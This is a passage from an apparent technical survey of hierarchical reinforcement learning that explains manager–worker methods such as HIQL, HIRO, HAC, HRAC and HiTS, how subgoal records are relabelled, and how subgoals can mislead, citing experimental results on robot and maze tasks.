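worker: V(sₜ₊₁, sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ)

Each policy then learns to imitate the recordings, with much more weight on choices that score well. For example, if the program is 100 steps from the goal, a recorded state 92 steps from the goal scores +8 as a subgoal. A state 105 steps away scores −5, so the manager learns to prefer the first.

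The manager and worker now receive the same kind of reward, −1 per step until the program reaches a target, and only the target differs. The worker doesn't receive the final goal. It trains only on subgoals that the program reached k steps later in the recorded data, which avoids training on impossible ones.

It may seem odd that splitting the policy in two should help when both halves rely on the same estimates. Park and colleagues explain it with a program on a line, T steps from its goal, whose value estimates have random errors proportional to distance. The cells to its left and right differ in true value by only 2, while the errors grow with T. A single-level policy therefore picks the wrong direction with probability

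Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

where σ is the size of the errors relative to distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A manager compares states k steps to either side, which differ by 2k, and a worker compares neighbouring cells for a target only k steps away. The probability that the two together choose wrongly is at most

Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(k² + 1))).

With T = 100, σ = 0.1 and k = 10, the single-level policy is wrong about 44% of the time and the two-level one at most 16%. The calculation assumes that errors at different states are independent, which Park and colleagues admit may not hold for a smooth neural network. HIQL also did better in their tests on mazes it hadn't seen in training. When the goal was at least 50 steps away, it chose the correct move 60% of the time, compared with 48% for a single-level learner. Over all distances, the difference was smaller,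 68% against 60%.

On a standard large maze for a simulated four-legged robot, HIQL succeeded about 88% of the time and its single-level counterpart about 51%. HIQL also kept most of its performance on most tasks when just a quarter of the recordings included actions, because only the worker needs them for training.

In unpredictable environments, HIQL's value function tends to overestimate states that were once followed by a lucky outcome. It learns only from sequences of states, so it doesn't separate the effect of an action from chance. A manager that relies on these estimates could choose a subgoal from which the worker is unlikely to make progress.

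### Better managers in 2026

Much of the recent work on HIQL tries to improve the manager. In the line example, if the goal were 1,000 steps away and k stayed the same, even the manager would be wrong about 44% of the time. Setting subgoals further apart would help the manager but make the worker's job harder.

In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) choose subgoals with a generative model instead of value estimates. This model, the manager, is similar to those that produce images, and it turns random noise into a plausible state k steps later. It learns to do this both with and without the final goal as input. To choose a subgoal, it uses the difference between the two predictions to shift its choice towards the goal.

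In a giant maze, a version of HIQL often set subgoals that crossed walls or got stuck in dead ends, while the new generative manager's subgoals followed the corridors. The new method outperformed earlier ones on a range of tasks, especially in mazes. The accompanying proof shows only that the generative manager does better if it picks the wrong direction less often than HIQL's manager, all else being equal. Zhang and colleagues note that the generative manager's errors may also increase with distance or where recordings are sparse.

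HIQL's manager describes the possible subgoals with a single bell curve, so if there are good routes to the left and right of a pillar, the curve may be centred on the pillar. *NFTR* (2026) uses a distribution with several peaks, which can keep the two routes separate. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses more flexible generative policies at both levels. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refines a coarse subgoal in stages, taking into account whether the worker can reach it.

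Later papers also try to improve the worker. In *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026), the worker chooses several actions at once, and its reward still depends only on reaching the subgoal. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) adds a method for learning skills that work in many places, which raised HIQL's results by at least 10% in giant mazes and by 30% on a task with drawers, windows and buttons. Gains of this size suggest that the manager isn't always what limits HIQL's performance.

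### Is exploration the main benefit?

Better scores don't show why hierarchy helps, so Nachum, Tang and colleagues tried to separate the possible reasons in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* In their four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to get round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, push a small block to a target, or push the block to a target in a maze. Single-level learners made almost no progress on any of them, while HIRO, a manager–worker system whose subgoals were x–y positions, did well.

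HIRO's manager normally sets a new subgoal every ten steps, both while gathering experience and while learning from it. Nachum and colleagues varied the two intervals separately. For learning, any interval longer than one step was enough, and lengthening it further brought no consistent gain. For gathering experience, longer intervals tended to help on three of the four tasks. But even with a new subgoal at every step, the system often made progress where single-level learners made none.

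Next they trained an ordinary single-level learner alongside HIRO, with 30% of its training data taken from HIRO's experience. When the single-level learner also used rewards summed over three steps, it did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. The summed rewards weren't enough without HIRO's experience. This is strong evidence that a single-level policy could represent and learn the solution but lacked the right experience.

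Finally, they tried to produce such experience without a manager. One method switched at random between a policy trained on the task reward and another trained to reach random positions. A second switched among five policies, all trained on the task reward. Each method matched the hierarchical system on three of the four tasks, though not the same three. Switching every few steps usually worked better than switching at every step.

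Nachum and colleagues conclude that exploration accounts for most of the benefit, though their tests don't yield an exact share. Using separate networks for reaching positions and for solving the task also helped. Performance dropped when the team merged them, even in the methods without a manager. They caution that other tasks and designs might give different results.

Director's results broadly agree. In the robot maze, it failed unless the manager received the exploration bonus. Giving the worker the bonus as well worsened performance because the robot's leg movements became chaotic. Plan2Explore's difficulties in the same maze suggest that a bonus for novelty isn't enough if the program explores one small movement at a time.

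### Benefits without exploration

Zhou and Kao (2025) point out in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* that exploration can't be the whole explanation, because HIQL learns from recordings and never explores. They looked for other causes, and first tested whether noisy values were one. They trained a single-level policy but judged its actions by how much closer they brought the agent to a nearby subgoal, which gives a clearer signal than a distant goal. On a large maze, this raised success from 16% to 55%, compared with 90% for HIQL. Clearer signals seem to account for about half of the gap.

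Zhou and Kao attribute much of the rest of HIQL's advantage to the recordings, which contain far more good actions for nearby targets than for distant goals. HIQL's worker trains only on nearby targets, so most of its training examples are good.

They then built a method that uses both effects without a manager. It trains a worker on nearby subgoals, then uses that worker to teach a single policy that sees only the final goal. The policy learns to imitate what the worker would do for subgoals taken from the recordings, with more weight on those that bring the program closer to the goal. After training, the policy acts without the worker. The table shows success rates on OGBench, a widely used set of offline tasks.

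| Task | Best earlier single-level method | HIQL | Zhou and Kao's single policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Point in a giant maze | 68% | 46% | 68% |
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 16% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid robot in a giant maze | 3% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm moving one cube | 68% | 15% | 72% |
| Robot arm with drawer, window and buttons | 51% | 38% | 63% |
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze, from images | 47% | 6% | 10% |
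| Robot arm moving one cube, from images | 60% | 89% | 88% |

HIQL does much better than earlier single-level methods in some mazes but worse on several other tasks. Zhou and Kao's policy scores higher than HIQL or within a percentage point of it in every row. However, they changed the settings for the single-cube task, which makes that comparison less even than it looks. With the usual settings, their policy succeeded only 32% of the time, which was still twice HIQL's rate.

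A manager that can be removed after training served to make learning easier. The planner in Thaler and Shefrin's model of self-control has a different role, because the doer would keep wanting more cashews however much it learned.

Removing the manager doesn't always work so well. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (Koirala and Fleming, 2025) also compressed a two-level policy into one that acts in a single step. Over 16 sets of maze recordings, the compressed policy succeeded 54% of the time on average, compared with 51% for HIQL, but its lead came from the mazes with a simple moving point. With the four-legged robot, HIQL did better on seven of eight sets and tied on the other. HIQL's largest lead, 67% to 40%, was in a large maze where the program had to combine pieces of separate recordings.

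In their billion-step experiments, Park and colleagues also compared one-level and two-level policies that only imitated recordings, without estimating values, so neither exploration nor clearer values could have helped. On some tasks, including the one with eight cubes, the two-level policy had some success where the one-level policy had practically none. They explain the difference by arguing that choosing a subgoal and then a movement towards it are each simpler to learn than choosing a movement for a distant goal directly.

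Their best method, SHARSA, adds a value estimate for the manager. The manager generates several subgoals by imitation and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The worker then imitates the recorded way of reaching it. SHARSA was the only approach with meaningful success on all four of their hardest tasks, though it didn't master them all. HIQL, by comparison, shortens the task for its policies but still learns its value function one step at a time.

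Later work therefore supports Nachum and colleagues' finding that a single-level policy can often match a hierarchy, but it does not support exploration as a general explanation of why hierarchies help. Most of these experiments measure performance on the tasks used for training, so they may miss a benefit that appears only later. Klissarov and colleagues point out that discovering a useful hierarchy takes computation and sometimes extra experience, and ask whether the benefits of using it later justify both.

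## How a manager learns while its worker is still changing

A manager learns which subgoals lead to task reward, but the result of each subgoal depends on the worker. When both train at once, the worker's behaviour keeps changing. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals*, Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021) compare this to two people trying to work together while the meaning of their words keeps shifting.

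### One subgoal, tried twice

Suppose a program is in a long corridor, with a side door three cells to the east and the goal just behind it. The manager sets a subgoal every ten steps, and this time it chooses the cell ten to the east. The worker is still untrained, so it wanders and ends up only three cells east, in front of the door. The next subgoal happens to be through the door, and the program reaches the goal. The manager stores a record that "ten cells east" led to reward.

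Much later, the manager sets the same subgoal from the same cell. By then the worker has learned to walk straight, so it goes ten cells east, past the door and into a dead end. The old record is now misleading, and the more the manager learns from it, the more often the program ends up in the dead end.

The two attempts also show two different failures. On the first, the worker could not do what it was told, which is *inability*. On the second, it did exactly what it was told and this didn't help, which is *useless obedience*. The worker's subgoal reward tells them apart, because it is low in the first case and high in the second. They also need different remedies. Inability calls for more training or an easier subgoal, while a worker that obeys to no use needs a different subgoal, or one that specifies more. (Inability happened to pay off in the corridor, but usually it doesn't.)

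A manager can avoid learning from misleading records by discarding them. Dayan and Hinton's managers learned only from commands that were obeyed, and many later systems learned only from fresh experience. But methods that reuse old experience usually need far fewer steps, which matters if the program controls a real robot. Several systems therefore keep the old records and correct them.

### Rewriting the manager's records

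HIRO, the system behind the exploration tests described earlier, comes from Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Its manager sets a subgoal g every ten steps, and g is a desired change in the state, such as "ten cells east of here". For the simulated robots in the main tests, g covered the position and orientation of the torso and limbs. After each step, the worker receives the reward

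r = −‖sₜ + g − sₜ₊₁‖,

which is minus the distance between the target, sₜ + g, and the new state. If the worker has to go ten cells east and moves one, its reward is −9. HIRO then changes g to "nine cells east", so the target stays in the same place.

FeUdal Networks measured the worker's progress in a space that the network had to learn first. HIRO measured it in the raw state, so the worker got a meaningful reward from the first step, before the manager had learned anything.

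To correct an old record, HIRO looks for a subgoal that would make the present worker repeat the old actions. It does this in four steps:

1. It takes a stored record of ten steps, with the states, the worker's actions, the original subgoal, the task reward and the final state.
2. It lists ten candidate subgoals. One is the original, one is the change that actually occurred, and the other eight are random variations on that change.
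3. For each candidate, it works out what the present worker would do in each of the recorded states and compares this with the recorded action. The score is −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖², where aᵢ is the recorded action and μ(sᵢ, gᵢ) is the present worker's choice.
4. It replaces the original subgoal with the candidate that has the highest score, and leaves the rest of the record as it was.

In the corridor, the candidates would include "ten east", "three east" and several close to three. The current worker would walk past the door if told "ten east", so that label scores badly. "Three east" probably fits best, and the corrected record would then show that going three cells east led to reward, which is still true.

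The correction is approximate. A trained worker might not repeat an untrained worker's erratic actions under any subgoal, so even the best candidate might be a poor fit. The labels also go out of date, and Gürtler and colleagues point out that HIRO has to repeat the procedure whenever the worker changes. The worker's own records don't have to be relabeled, because the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

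HIRO's results were a large advance in 2018. Two of its tasks, the U-shaped corridor and the obstacle to push aside, also appeared in the later exploration tests. In a third, the robot had to push a block into a chasm and cross it. The best policies from ten million steps of training succeeded on these tasks 99%, 92% and 66% of the time, respectively. A reconstruction of FeUdal Networks scored zero on all three, though Nachum and colleagues had to write the code themselves and left out the memory component.

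Nachum and colleagues also tested HIRO without relabelling. It still did quite well, but fell clearly behind full HIRO on the two tasks with blocks. In another test, they trained the worker alone for two million steps and then froze it, so it no longer changed while the manager learned. This hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker has to keep learning because different stages need different movements. On a simpler task, collecting apples and avoiding bombs, the frozen worker did better than full HIRO, which they took as a sign that their relabelling correction could be improved.

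### Assuming a perfect worker

*Hierarchical Actor-Critic* (HAC) corrects the records differently, by training the manager as if its worker were already perfect (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017, *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*). If the worker misses its subgoal, HAC replaces that subgoal in the record with the state the worker reached.

In one example, a robot is trying to reach a yellow flag, and its worker has five actions to reach each subgoal. The manager picks a first subgoal, but the worker ends up at a different state, s₁. The manager then records s₁ as both the subgoal and the result. A perfect worker told to go to s₁ would have produced the same record, so the record remains valid however much the real worker changes.

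HIRO and HAC would often choose similar labels, but they differ when the present worker is imprecise. If the worker tends to stop at the third cell when its goal is the fourth, HIRO may label the corridor record "four east", while HAC always labels it "three east". HIRO therefore trains the manager to direct the worker as it currently behaves, while HAC trains it to direct a future worker that reliably reaches its goals.

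This assumption restricts the rewards HAC can use. The route a perfect worker would have taken to s₁ is unknown, so the manager's reward can depend only on where the worker ended up. Levy and colleagues use −1 for each subgoal until the program reaches the final goal, then 0. This scheme can't reward the manager for an apple collected on the way.

The program may still rarely reach the final goal by chance, so HAC also adds copies of the records that replace the goal with a state the program did reach. Every sequence then contains at least one success. HIRO's designers tried something similar for their worker. It learned faster at first but soon stopped improving, perhaps because it had to learn to reach almost any conceivable subgoal, not just those its manager set.

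Levy and colleagues found that a two-level HAC system did much better than HIRO at balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and moving a four-legged robot to a target. Three levels did better than two on all their tasks. Their comparison doesn't show which relabelling method is better, because HIRO lacked the copied successes and rewards were rare in the tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the relabelling methods themselves in a U-shaped maze, averaging over five runs. Both methods sped up learning, but HIRO's worked better.

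### Subgoals the worker can't reach

A manager that assumes a perfect worker never learns which subgoals the worker cannot reach. HAC's rewritten records contain only subgoals that the worker reached, so the manager has no evidence about distant ones. Its network still estimates their value, and if some of these estimates happen to be too high, the manager will choose those subgoals even though the worker cannot reach them.

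Levy and colleagues have the manager test some of its subgoals (30% in their experiments). During a test, the worker stops exploring and takes the actions it currently rates best. If it doesn't reach the subgoal within its limit of H actions, the manager receives a penalty of −H, and the record of the attempt keeps the original subgoal. The manager learns from these penalties which subgoals its worker can't yet reach, as a planner might learn the limits of its doer.

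The effect of testing depends on the subgoal. If even a perfect worker couldn't reach it in time, the manager receives only penalties and learns to avoid it. If the present worker can reach it, testing changes almost nothing. If the worker could learn to reach it but hasn't mastered it yet, the manager averages the penalties with more favourable rewritten records. For example, with H = 5, four records suggesting a value of −2 and one penalty of −5 average −2.6. The manager will therefore somewhat prefer subgoals the worker can already reach, but it won't stop choosing those the worker is still learning.

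When Levy and colleagues removed the tests, the managers always learned to set unrealistic subgoals. They also tried penalising every miss, including those made while the worker was exploring. This also did much worse than the normal version, probably because managers chose subgoals that were too close and then needed long sequences of them.

HIRO doesn't test subgoals at all. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) plotted the subgoals that its manager set in a maze and found some inside the walls. The same work describes HRAC, a method that keeps subgoals within reach by penalising the manager for choosing any state more than k steps away. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it. The penalty is proportional to

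max(d/k − 1, 0),

where d is the smallest number of steps in which any policy could get there. With k = 10, a subgoal 15 steps away incurs a penalty of 0.5 times a chosen weight, and anything within ten steps incurs none.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the manager loses nothing by giving up distant subgoals, provided that the outcome of every action is certain and the worker is perfect. Suppose the manager sets a cell 40 steps away as the subgoal. A perfect worker's first ten moves take it to some cell on the shortest route. If the manager had set that nearer cell as the subgoal instead, the worker would have made the same ten moves.

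The system also has to learn which states are close together. HRAC keeps a table of state pairs that the program has visited within k steps of each other, then trains a network to generalise from it. The worker's changes help, because its earlier versions took different routes and so reveal more connections between states. But the table must cover every explored state, which limits the method to small or simplified spaces. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a problem in very large state spaces, and in the robot tasks they used only x–y positions and divided the floor into cells.

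HRAC beat HIRO on four of the five tasks tested and roughly matched it on the other, a maze where rewards were frequent. HRAC still performed well with random noise added to the robot's position. Replacing its graded penalty with a HAC-style negative reward made it perform worse.

With HRAC, the manager less often sets subgoals the worker can't reach, but HRAC does little to prevent reachable subgoals that don't help with the task. In one task, the program must pick up a key before it can open a chest. If the chest is within k steps, the manager is allowed to choose it as a subgoal even while the key is still on the floor. The worker can reach the chest, so only the task reward can teach the manager to fetch the key first.

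### Reachable but unreliable subgoals

A worker that is still learning may not reliably reach a state that a perfect worker could reach. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, give the example of a manager choosing between a narrow doorway and a nearby junction. The worker can reach both, but it sometimes fails to get through the doorway. Their method, Stable Subgoal Selection, encourages the manager to choose the junction.

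S3 trains a network to predict where the worker will be ten steps after receiving a subgoal. The prediction is a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent outcomes such as "through the door" and "stuck beside it" separately. S3 uses the total variance of the prediction to measure how unpredictable the outcome is. The manager earns extra reward if its latest subgoal had a more predictable outcome than the one before, and loses reward if it had a less predictable one.

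These additions mostly cancel over an episode. Srivastava and Jerath chose this form, known as *potential-based shaping*, because it is meant to leave the best policy unchanged. If it works exactly as intended, S3 helps the manager learn sooner without making it permanently cautious.

Srivastava and Jerath added S3 to HRAC and compared it with HRAC alone and with HIRO, using the same three types of robot task as the HIRO paper. After five million steps, S3 succeeded 37% of the time on the chasm task, HIRO 6% and HRAC 0%. On the task with an obstructing block, S3 succeeded 19% of the time, HIRO 13% and HRAC 18%, but the standard errors were at least 10 percentage points, so there was no clear winner. In the maze, all three succeeded about 80% of the time. S3's advantage on the chasm task makes sense, because a slightly misplaced block can permanently ruin the attempt. But the size of that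 advantage is uncertain, because the HIRO paper reported 66% for its best policy on its own version of the task, after twice as much training.

A predictable subgoal is also not necessarily useful. The trained worker in the corridor walks into the dead end every time, so S3's network would give that subgoal a very low variance. Only the task reward discourages the manager from choosing it.

### When a faster worker does worse

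HAC rewrites its records to correct for where the worker ended up, but not for when it got there. The worker returns control to the manager as soon as it reaches a subgoal, so the manager's decisions come earlier as the worker gets faster. This is harmless in a maze where nothing else moves, but if there is a moving platform or ball, the worker can reach the same subgoal at the wrong time.

Gürtler and colleagues saw this in a simulated tennis task, where a robot arm had to return a ball to a target area. HAC learned to return a small fraction of the balls, but its results got worse after about 1.5 million steps. The worker had become so quick that a short sequence of subgoals could no longer produce a well-timed stroke. In another task, a ship had to delay setting its sails to avoid hitting a closed drawbridge. Once HAC's worker was fast, its manager couldn't make it wait. This is useless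 obedience caused by training, since the worker got better at its own job while the whole system did worse.

One remedy, called HiTS, attaches a time to each subgoal. The manager specifies a state and a number of steps, and the worker keeps control until that time is up. The worker receives a reward of 1 if it is close enough to the state at that moment and 0 otherwise, so it gets nothing for arriving early and then leaving. The manager receives a small penalty for every subgoal, which discourages it from issuing too many.

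With the time fixed, a worker that gets faster no longer changes what the rest of the world is doing when the manager next decides. Gürtler and colleagues prove that this, together with HAC's rewritten records, makes the manager's learning problem stable. The proof assumes that the worker has no influence on its surroundings. A racket violates this assumption when it hits a ball, but only for an instant, and the manager can learn to time a subgoal for the moment of contact.

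In a task where the program had to set a platform moving at the right moment, HiTS reached a success rate of about 86%, while HAC stalled at around 40%. Adding the clock time to HAC's subgoals made HAC perform worse, because its worker kept pursuing subgoals whose time had passed. In the tennis task, HiTS returned about 40% of the balls to the target area after 20 million steps.

Timed subgoals have drawbacks. The manager must choose when each subgoal should be reached as well as the subgoal itself, and results on the platform and tennis tasks varied widely from run to run. The proof no longer applies if the worker constantly affects its surroundings, although HiTS still learned one such task, catching a ball on a string in a cup.

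### Easier subgoals, worse results

A subgoal can also fail because it leaves out something important. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) studies goals that specify only a position. A simulated walking robot might reach the right spot while falling over, which satisfies the subgoal but makes the next one impossible. The paper tests a method that trains a policy to act towards a distant goal as it would towards a nearer one on the way. This method did well except with hopping and walking robots, where this problem arose. The paper's own method, which trains the policy on the combined value of all the subgoals along the route, had the best average over five environments.

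The same problem appears when the two levels train separately. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that follows written instructions. The manager takes a camera image and generates a series of further images as subgoals, and the worker chooses movements to get from one image to the next. Both first learn by imitating human demonstrations. The manager's subgoals therefore reflect what a human operator would have done, which the worker may be unable to do. The worker also has not trained on the manager's own plans.

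The ORCHID method lets the manager and worker attempt each task several times and keeps the first success. The manager then learns to generate the images that the worker actually passed through, and the worker learns to repeat the movements that succeeded under the manager's plans. The process then repeats. ORCHID gives no subgoal reward and keeps a record only if the whole task succeeded. This filters out both failures, but it doesn't show which one caused an unsuccessful attempt.

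To separate the two, Grislain and colleagues retrained one level at a time, using the same number of examples each time. The table shows how many of five consecutive tasks the robot completed on average, and how far, in pixel values, the images it reached were from the manager's goal images.

| Manager learned from | Worker learned from | Tasks completed | Distance, all subgoals | Distance, last subgoal |
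|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human demonstrations | Human demonstrations | 2.69 | 12.30 | 16.73 |
| The pair's successes | Human demonstrations | 2.45 | 11.42 | 14.58 |
| Human demonstrations | The pair's successes | 2.86 | 12.76 | 15.60 |
| The pair's successes | The pair's successes | 2.89 | 12.56 | 12.80 |

Retraining only the manager brought the results closer to its subgoals, but the robot completed fewer tasks. It failed less often because it couldn't reach a subgoal, and more often because reaching the subgoal didn't help with the task. Grislain and colleagues explain that a subgoal image doesn't show everything that matters. Several movements can produce nearly the same image, but some leave the gripper at an angle that ruins the next step. The worker, which had not been retrained, had learned which movements to choose for human-style subgoals, but not for the new ones.

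Retraining only the worker accounted for most of the gain in completed tasks. The new worker had adapted to the subgoals its own manager set, but it hadn't improved in general. With subgoals taken from human demonstrations, it succeeded on 87.6% of single tasks, compared with 90.0% for the old worker.

The gains were much larger over several rounds with a growing set of examples. The average rose from 2.69 tasks to 4.28 after three rounds and 4.52 after a fourth, longer one. FLOWER, a single model with 950 million parameters and far more training data, averaged 4.35. On a simpler set of tasks with blocks, one round raised success from 70% to over 94%. When training started with only ten demonstrations per task, success rose from 15.6% to 72.6% over ten rounds. The method needs some early successes to learn from, and it makes little progress on tasks where the first pair almost never succeeds.

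## How a worker can meet its subgoal and miss the purpose

In a constructed example, a program is in a room with a locked door. It can reach the door in four moves, or in six if it collects a key on the way. The task gives a reward of 10 if the program opens the door with the key, and nothing otherwise. The manager sets the subgoal "at the door", and the worker receives a subgoal reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each move after the first.

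The direct route gives the worker a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, and the route past the key gives it 0.9⁵ = 0.590. A well-trained worker therefore goes straight to the door, and the manager receives no reward.

If the manager instead sets the subgoal "at the door with the key", the direct route gives the worker no reward, while the longer one still gives it 0.590. The worker therefore fetches the key, and the task gives a reward of 10.

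The manager can set this subgoal only if the subgoal representation records whether the program has the key. If subgoals are x–y positions, the manager could instead set the key's cell as one subgoal and the door as the next. That works if walking over the key picks it up, but if picking it up requires a separate action, the worker has no reason to perform that action. Giving the worker a share of the task reward would also help, and in this example 2.5% is enough, provided the door opens on arrival.

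Features missing from a subgoal also cause failures in real experiments. For example, the subgoal images for Grislain and colleagues' robot arm left out the angle of the gripper.

### Costs on the way

A subgoal can describe the final state perfectly and still leave out what happens before it. Suppose the worker can fetch the key and reach the door by two routes. One takes six moves and passes a toll gate that subtracts 5 points from the task reward, while the other takes eight moves and has no penalty. The worker's own return is 0.590 on the toll route and 0.478 on the other, so it prefers the toll route. The final state doesn't show whether the worker passed the gate, so no description of that state can rule out the toll route. The worker's reward has to change to account for the toll.

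*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes such a change for options. While the option runs, it collects the task's own reward, including any penalties. When it stops, it also receives a bonus for reaching a chosen feature, such as being in a hallway. The bonus is large only if the final state has both the feature and a high estimated value. If the worker in the example had to pay the toll on its third move, the short route would be worth about −3.5 to it, and it would take the free route.

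Penalizing the worker isn't always right, though. Dietterich describes a taxi that loses a point for every move and uses a unit of fuel for every square. If the tank runs dry before the passenger arrives, the taxi loses 20 points and the trip ends. The worker's job is to drive to a given place, and the fuel level should make no difference to how it does that. But if the worker can't see the fuel gauge and still receives the −20, it can't predict when the penalty will come, which distorts its estimates. Dietterich proposes that the designer split the reward, so that the worker receives the penalty for each move and the top level receives the penalty for an empty tank.

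The two cases differ in which level can avoid the cost. The worker chooses whether to pass the toll gate, while the manager chooses whether to send the taxi to the filling station. Dietterich expects designers to find the split easy in most tasks, but leaves a method for automating it to future research.

### A misleading measure of distance

Many workers earn more reward the closer they are to the subgoal in a straight line. Suppose the subgoal is two cells north of the program, behind a wall, and the only way through is a gap four cells to the east. The trip takes ten moves: four east, two north and four west. If the reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance, the trip earns the worker −27.3 over ten steps. Standing still earns it −20. If only those ten steps count, the worker maximises its reward by never going to the subgoal. (A worker that also counted later steps might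 make the trip, because waiting at the subgoal costs nothing.)

In this case the worker doesn't even meet its subgoal. The manager may have chosen a good subgoal, but the formula for the subgoal reward measures it poorly.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes a remedy called G4RL. While the program explores, it builds a graph whose nodes are the states it has visited. Each time it passes directly from one state to another, it strengthens the link between them. A network then learns to turn each state into a vector, so that the product of two vectors is large when the program often moves between those states. The worker's reward becomes

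r = −‖s′ − g‖² + α E(s′)·E(g),

where s′ is the new state, g is the subgoal, E is the network and α is a weight. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall are close by the first term but have few links in the graph, so the second term gives the worker little for pressing against the wall.

The underlying problem, according to the original paper on G4RL, *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025), is that there is rarely a straight path from the current state to the subgoal. Zhang added G4RL to HIRO and HRAC, and both improved significantly in a maze, in the same maze with rare reward, and in a task where the robot gathers objects. G4RL also gives the manager extra reward for choosing subgoals that are easy to reach, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from correcting the worker's reward. The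 method roughly doubled the training time, though checking the graph less often reduces this increase. It also treats every link in the graph as two-way.

### Arriving in a state that the next subgoal can't start from

A robot whose subgoal is to reach the door with the key may arrive holding the key by the wrong end. It has met that subgoal, but the next one, turning the key to open the door, is now much harder.

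Researchers who build robots from separately trained skills often run into this problem. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) calls it the "hand-off" problem, where one skill ends in a state that the next wasn't trained on or can't solve. Researchers can deal with it in several ways, but all have drawbacks.

One way to connect skills is to train the next skill to start from wherever the previous one ends, but the range of starting states can grow with every skill in the chain. Another is to train an extra policy that moves the robot from the end of one skill to the start of the next, but this assumes that the robot can discover such a movement by exploring at random.

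*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) changes the earlier skill's reward instead, in a furniture assembly task. A network learns to recognise states from which the next skill succeeds, and the earlier skill earns extra reward for ending in states the network rates highly. In the example with the key, the worker would earn more reward for arriving with the key the right way round, even if the subgoal didn't include this.

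Matching each skill only to the next one may not be enough. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) points out that small deviations can build up along the chain until a later skill fails. Its method therefore ends each skill in a state from which all the remaining subtasks are likely to succeed.

*BOSS* (2025), a benchmark for long tasks, criticises all these repairs for assuming that the robot can reach the starting states of every skill and that its designers can keep adjusting the skills. *LodeStar* (2025), a paper on robot hands, says that such methods typically need a lot of practice in the environment, labelled demonstrations or heavy computation. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* avoids some of these demands by redefining the subtasks so that they fit together better from the start.

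### Best for each part or best for the whole

Dietterich defined this problem precisely. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it collects the most task reward of any policy that the hierarchy allows. Dietterich's method finds a *recursively optimal* policy, in which each part maximizes only its own reward, and this policy can earn much less task reward than the hierarchically optimal one.

Dietterich's example is a robot in a room with two doors on the right. The goal is in the next room, and the robot loses a point for every move. The subtask "exit" ends when the robot goes through either door, and both count as equally good, so the robot learns to take the nearer one. But the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. A robot that starts two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one therefore leaves by the lower door and reaches the goal in eight moves,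 when the upper door would have taken six.

The fault is entirely in the ratings of the subtask's two endings. The state includes everything the robot needs, and the robot receives the correct penalty for every move. If the designer rated the upper door at −2 and the lower one at −6, the robot would use the lower door only where it was more than four moves closer, as it should. The recursively optimal policy would then also be hierarchically optimal.

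Nobody knows how to rate a subtask's possible endings correctly until they have solved the rest of the problem. Dean and Lin (1995) guessed the ratings, solved all the subtasks, used the solution to improve the guesses, and repeated the process. They proved that this eventually gives the hierarchically optimal policy, but it can take as long as solving the undivided problem. In his experiments, Dietterich rated every desired ending at 0 and every other ending at a large penalty, such as −100.

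The condition that ends a subtask has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever, completing a subtask each time. In a larger maze, Dietterich wanted a subtask to take the robot along a hallway to an intersection. If reaching any intersection completes the subtask, the robot learns to step back into the one it has just left, so the designer has to require a different one.

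One reason to accept some of this loss is that a robot that treats both doors equally can use the same exit routine wherever the goal is. A routine that chose the better door would need to know the goal's location, and the robot would have to learn a separate version for each location. Klissarov and colleagues compare this tradeoff to writing software in a high-level language, where ready-made functions save the programmer work but the program runs more slowly.

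The two-door example proves that a hierarchy can cause a loss, but the size of the loss depends on the task and can be small. In a version of the taxi task where the passenger sometimes changes destination mid-trip, Dietterich's method took about 40,000 steps to match the best policy its hierarchy allowed. An ordinary single-level learner took about twice as long to reach that level but went on to do better, because the hierarchy was slow to react when the destination changed. Having the program choose its subtask again after every move removed this disadvantage as well.

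### How much a subgoal representation can lose

*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) proves an upper limit on how much task reward can be lost when subgoals leave out some features of the state.

They compare two managers. One chooses directly among all possible behaviours lasting c steps. The other can only set subgoals, so it gets only the behaviours with which its worker responds to them. The loss is the largest difference in value between the two, over all starting states:

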